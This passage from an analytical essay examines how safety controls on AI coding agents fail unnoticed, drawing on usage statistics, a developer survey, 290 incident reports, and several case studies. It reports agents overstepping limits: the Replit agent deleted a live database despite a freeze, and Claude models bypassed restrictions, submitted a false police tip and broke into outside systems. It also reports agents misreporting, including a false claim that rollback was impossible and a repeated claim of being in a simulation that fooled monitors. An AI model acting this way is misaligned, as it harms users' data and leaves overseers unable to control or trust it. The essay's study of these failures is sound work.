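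The 97% figure excludes every command that ran without a prompt, often because of a saved rule. Suppose a user tires of approving Python commands and adds a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`. In Manual mode, the harness then runs matching commands without asking, in this session and later ones. Python can run any code, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so the rule exempts most of the actions the prompts were meant to catch. An explicitly invoked control now has an exception that applies automatically. Prompts still appear for other commands, so the session looks supervised, and the user sees no sign that a harmful Python command ran without one.

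In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. If these are shares of all active users, as seems likely, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one.

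A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks and their prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines users who removed all checks with users who made a single exception, so it is a poor measure of how exposed they were.

Anthropic collected these figures before auto mode became the default. A developer may now switch from auto mode to Manual mode to supervise a delicate task more closely. Switching reactivates any broad rules that auto mode had suspended, so the developer may get fewer prompts than expected.

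Anthropic also had a model check real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have worked more carefully or on different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session.

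At Gusto, a payroll software company, the permission checker refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions after mid-May. In the other sessions, users saw no refusals that would have shown them the checker was working.

### Fewer prompts with a sandbox, but for how many users?

When Anthropic announced its sandboxing feature, it reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Most of this reduction probably follows from the design, since commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits can run without a prompt. The figure does not show whether sandboxing reduced harm or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

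Neither that announcement nor the August article gives the share of users who enable the sandbox. The August article counts users with allow rules and sessions with permissions bypassed, but not sandboxed sessions. The missing share matters because the sandbox is off by default, and the email experiments showed that people can forget to use an optional control even when they want its protection. The 84% figure comes from employees of the company that built the sandbox, and could describe the experience of many customers or very few.

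### Developers' accounts of their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered detailed questions about permissions. Respondents could select more than one habit, and 47.7% of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

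A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which fits the research on habituation to repeated warnings. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since people were describing their own behaviour. The answers also conflict somewhat. Asked a different question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully.

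Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This selective attention could make a 97% approval rate compatible with reasonable care, but only if people can recognise a dangerous request at a glance. Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw.

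Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, because they relied on the sandbox. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. Relying on the sandbox is sensible if it is running and covers the action. But if a missing program makes Claude Code run commands without the sandbox, a developer who doesn't notice loses its protection and may also approve commands they would otherwise have questioned. The interviews show that some people pay less attention when they rely on a sandbox, but not how many do.

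The participants also had trouble seeing what agents did. Although 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who sees only that the prompts have stopped may be unable to tell whether the agent has found a harmless alternative or a way around the limit.

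Of the respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and one interviewee wanted a single place that showed which permissions were active. Such a display could help users find rules they had forgotten. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

### 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files

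In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software faults. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

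They classified the reports by cause, and several causes correspond to the four failure types. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their categories.

| Cause | Reports | What went wrong | Closest failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user let actions run without prompts | Never on |
| Evicted instruction | 28 | The instruction dropped out when the harness shortened a long conversation | Lapsed |
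| Shell loophole | 77 | Limits on the built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands | Not covering |
| Effect-blind filter | 52 | A filter judged a command's text without knowing its effects | Not covering or wrong decision |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | The model had the instruction but did not follow it | Wrong decision |
| Uninformative approval | 31 | The prompt did not show what the command would do | Wrong decision |

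One report can have several causes, so the numbers cannot be added together. They do show that the gap between file tools and shell commands, which Anthropic's manuals describe, causes trouble in practice. They also distinguish instructions the model ignores from instructions that have disappeared from the conversation, which a user could easily confuse. A better model might follow the first kind, but it can't follow the second.

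Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or building a project, and the harness then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. In a similar case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users can see a false block, and it may do no harm itself, but it can lead them to switch off protection and forget to restore it.

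Among the reports that showed when, if ever, users noticed the harm, users noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. The cases users missed typically involved leaked passwords or access keys, and security researchers reported them. These percentages don't show when users noticed that a safety control had failed. A developer who finds an empty folder knows at once that files are missing, but may only then learn that the protection had been off for weeks.

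In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved some permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This could limit the harm when an earlier control fails silently, but only for changes to files. Like Caper, the file system cannot undo a leak, so it also has to block access to files containing passwords beforehand.

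### What four cases add

Report counts give little detail about how failures were discovered. The table classifies four better-documented cases based on public accounts.

| Case | Control | Kind | Main failure type | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | An order to freeze changes | Explicitly invoked | Wrong decision | Within a day |
| OpenClaw email deletions, February 2026 | An instruction to wait for approval | Explicitly invoked | Lapsed | Apparently minutes after the deletions began |
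| False police tip, July 2026 | A list of forbidden actions in a test's instructions | Ambient | Not covering | Up to 81 days |
| Anthropic's test environments, 2026 | Isolation from the internet | Ambient | Never on | About seven months in the longest known case |

### Two instructions that failed

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, an online platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his company's live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

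In a post of 18 July 2025, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before it deleted the database. Despite the freeze, nothing outside the model stopped the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", which would require a limit that the agent could not ignore.

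The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that included database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback and got his data back, according to Vanlightly, who writes about software. An agent can therefore wrongly claim that a safeguard works or that it doesn't, and a user who believes the agent may give up on a safeguard that works.

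The second case involved Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison quoted on 23 February 2026, she said this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting her email. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent four messages from her phone, first asking what it was doing and then ordering it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

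The deletions were the first sign that the original instruction had lapsed. Her orders to stop also failed, but she could see that immediately. The inbox in the earlier test was too small to make the conversation long enough for the instruction to lapse. A developer who tests an instruction only in a short session would miss this kind of failure too.

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), attributes the loss of hundreds of emails to an agent that ignored Yue's commands. That describes how the agent responded to her orders to stop, but by her own account it no longer had the original instruction. A researcher who relied on the summary would probably classify the case as disobedience and overlook the missing instruction.

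### A false tip that nobody reported

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted an invented tip, writing as someone who might have seen a person near the scene.

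The test's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, opening accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is mainly a failure of coverage. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a list of exceptions permits anything its author forgets to include. But a false tip about a murder is arguably destructive, in which case the model also misapplied a rule it had.

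The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but did not separate the two, so their statement does not establish how long Anthropic itself was unaware.

The police website's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. This kept the tip from misleading them, but probably also helped it go unnoticed, because no detective followed it up and complained. The protection that limited the harm was on the police's side, outside Anthropic's control.

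Anthropic's report also describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, reaching restricted data and getting around limits in its web-fetching tool. In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic says most of these cases involved "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, but has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

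### Test environments that were not isolated

AI companies use isolated environments to test what a model might do in an attack without endangering real systems. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models reaching real-world systems during safety tests (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

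In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The isolation was an ambient control that had never been on, and the prompts falsely indicated that it was working. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

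Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found this incident in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

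The models' own accounts were unreliable. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real. One model eventually recognised its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the session.

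Anthropic then tested whether other controls would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's checker would have blocked two of them, and new monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident, because they treated the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation as true. A second control gives less protection if it relies on the same mistaken account as the first. Anthropic tested these controls on incidents it already knew about, so they could perform worse on unfamiliar failures.

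### Failures missing from the records

These cases are public because someone saw damage or searched for it. Suppose a sandbox fails to start in 1,000 sessions, and the agent visibly damages something in ten of them. If every affected user posts a report, the public record will contain the ten failures that someone noticed and none of the other 990. The finding that 83% of users noticed harm immediately therefore doesn't measure the chance of noticing a failed control.

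Searching internal records can uncover some of the missing cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes an automated review of recent tests of unreleased models. The review found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. No outside victim could have reported these failures, so they would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not looked for them. Companies that search thoroughly and publish the results may appear to have more failures than companies that do neither.

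Harmful actions that a safety control blocks are easier to document than those it misses. Anthropic lists three actions that auto mode blocked when its own staff were using it, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Anthropic could count these refusals, but an action that auto mode's checker wrongly allows looks like any other permitted action until someone discovers the harm.

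Reporting bias may affect the two kinds of control differently. Someone who typed "don't delete anything" remembers doing so and can say which control failed. Someone whose default sandbox stopped working may never have known it existed, and would report a deleted folder without mentioning the sandbox. Public reports could therefore make typed instructions look less reliable than ambient controls. But people who forget to turn on an optional sandbox may blame themselves and report nothing, which would hide failures of explicitly invoked controls too. Measuring the difference would require records of which controls were running in each session, including sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong.
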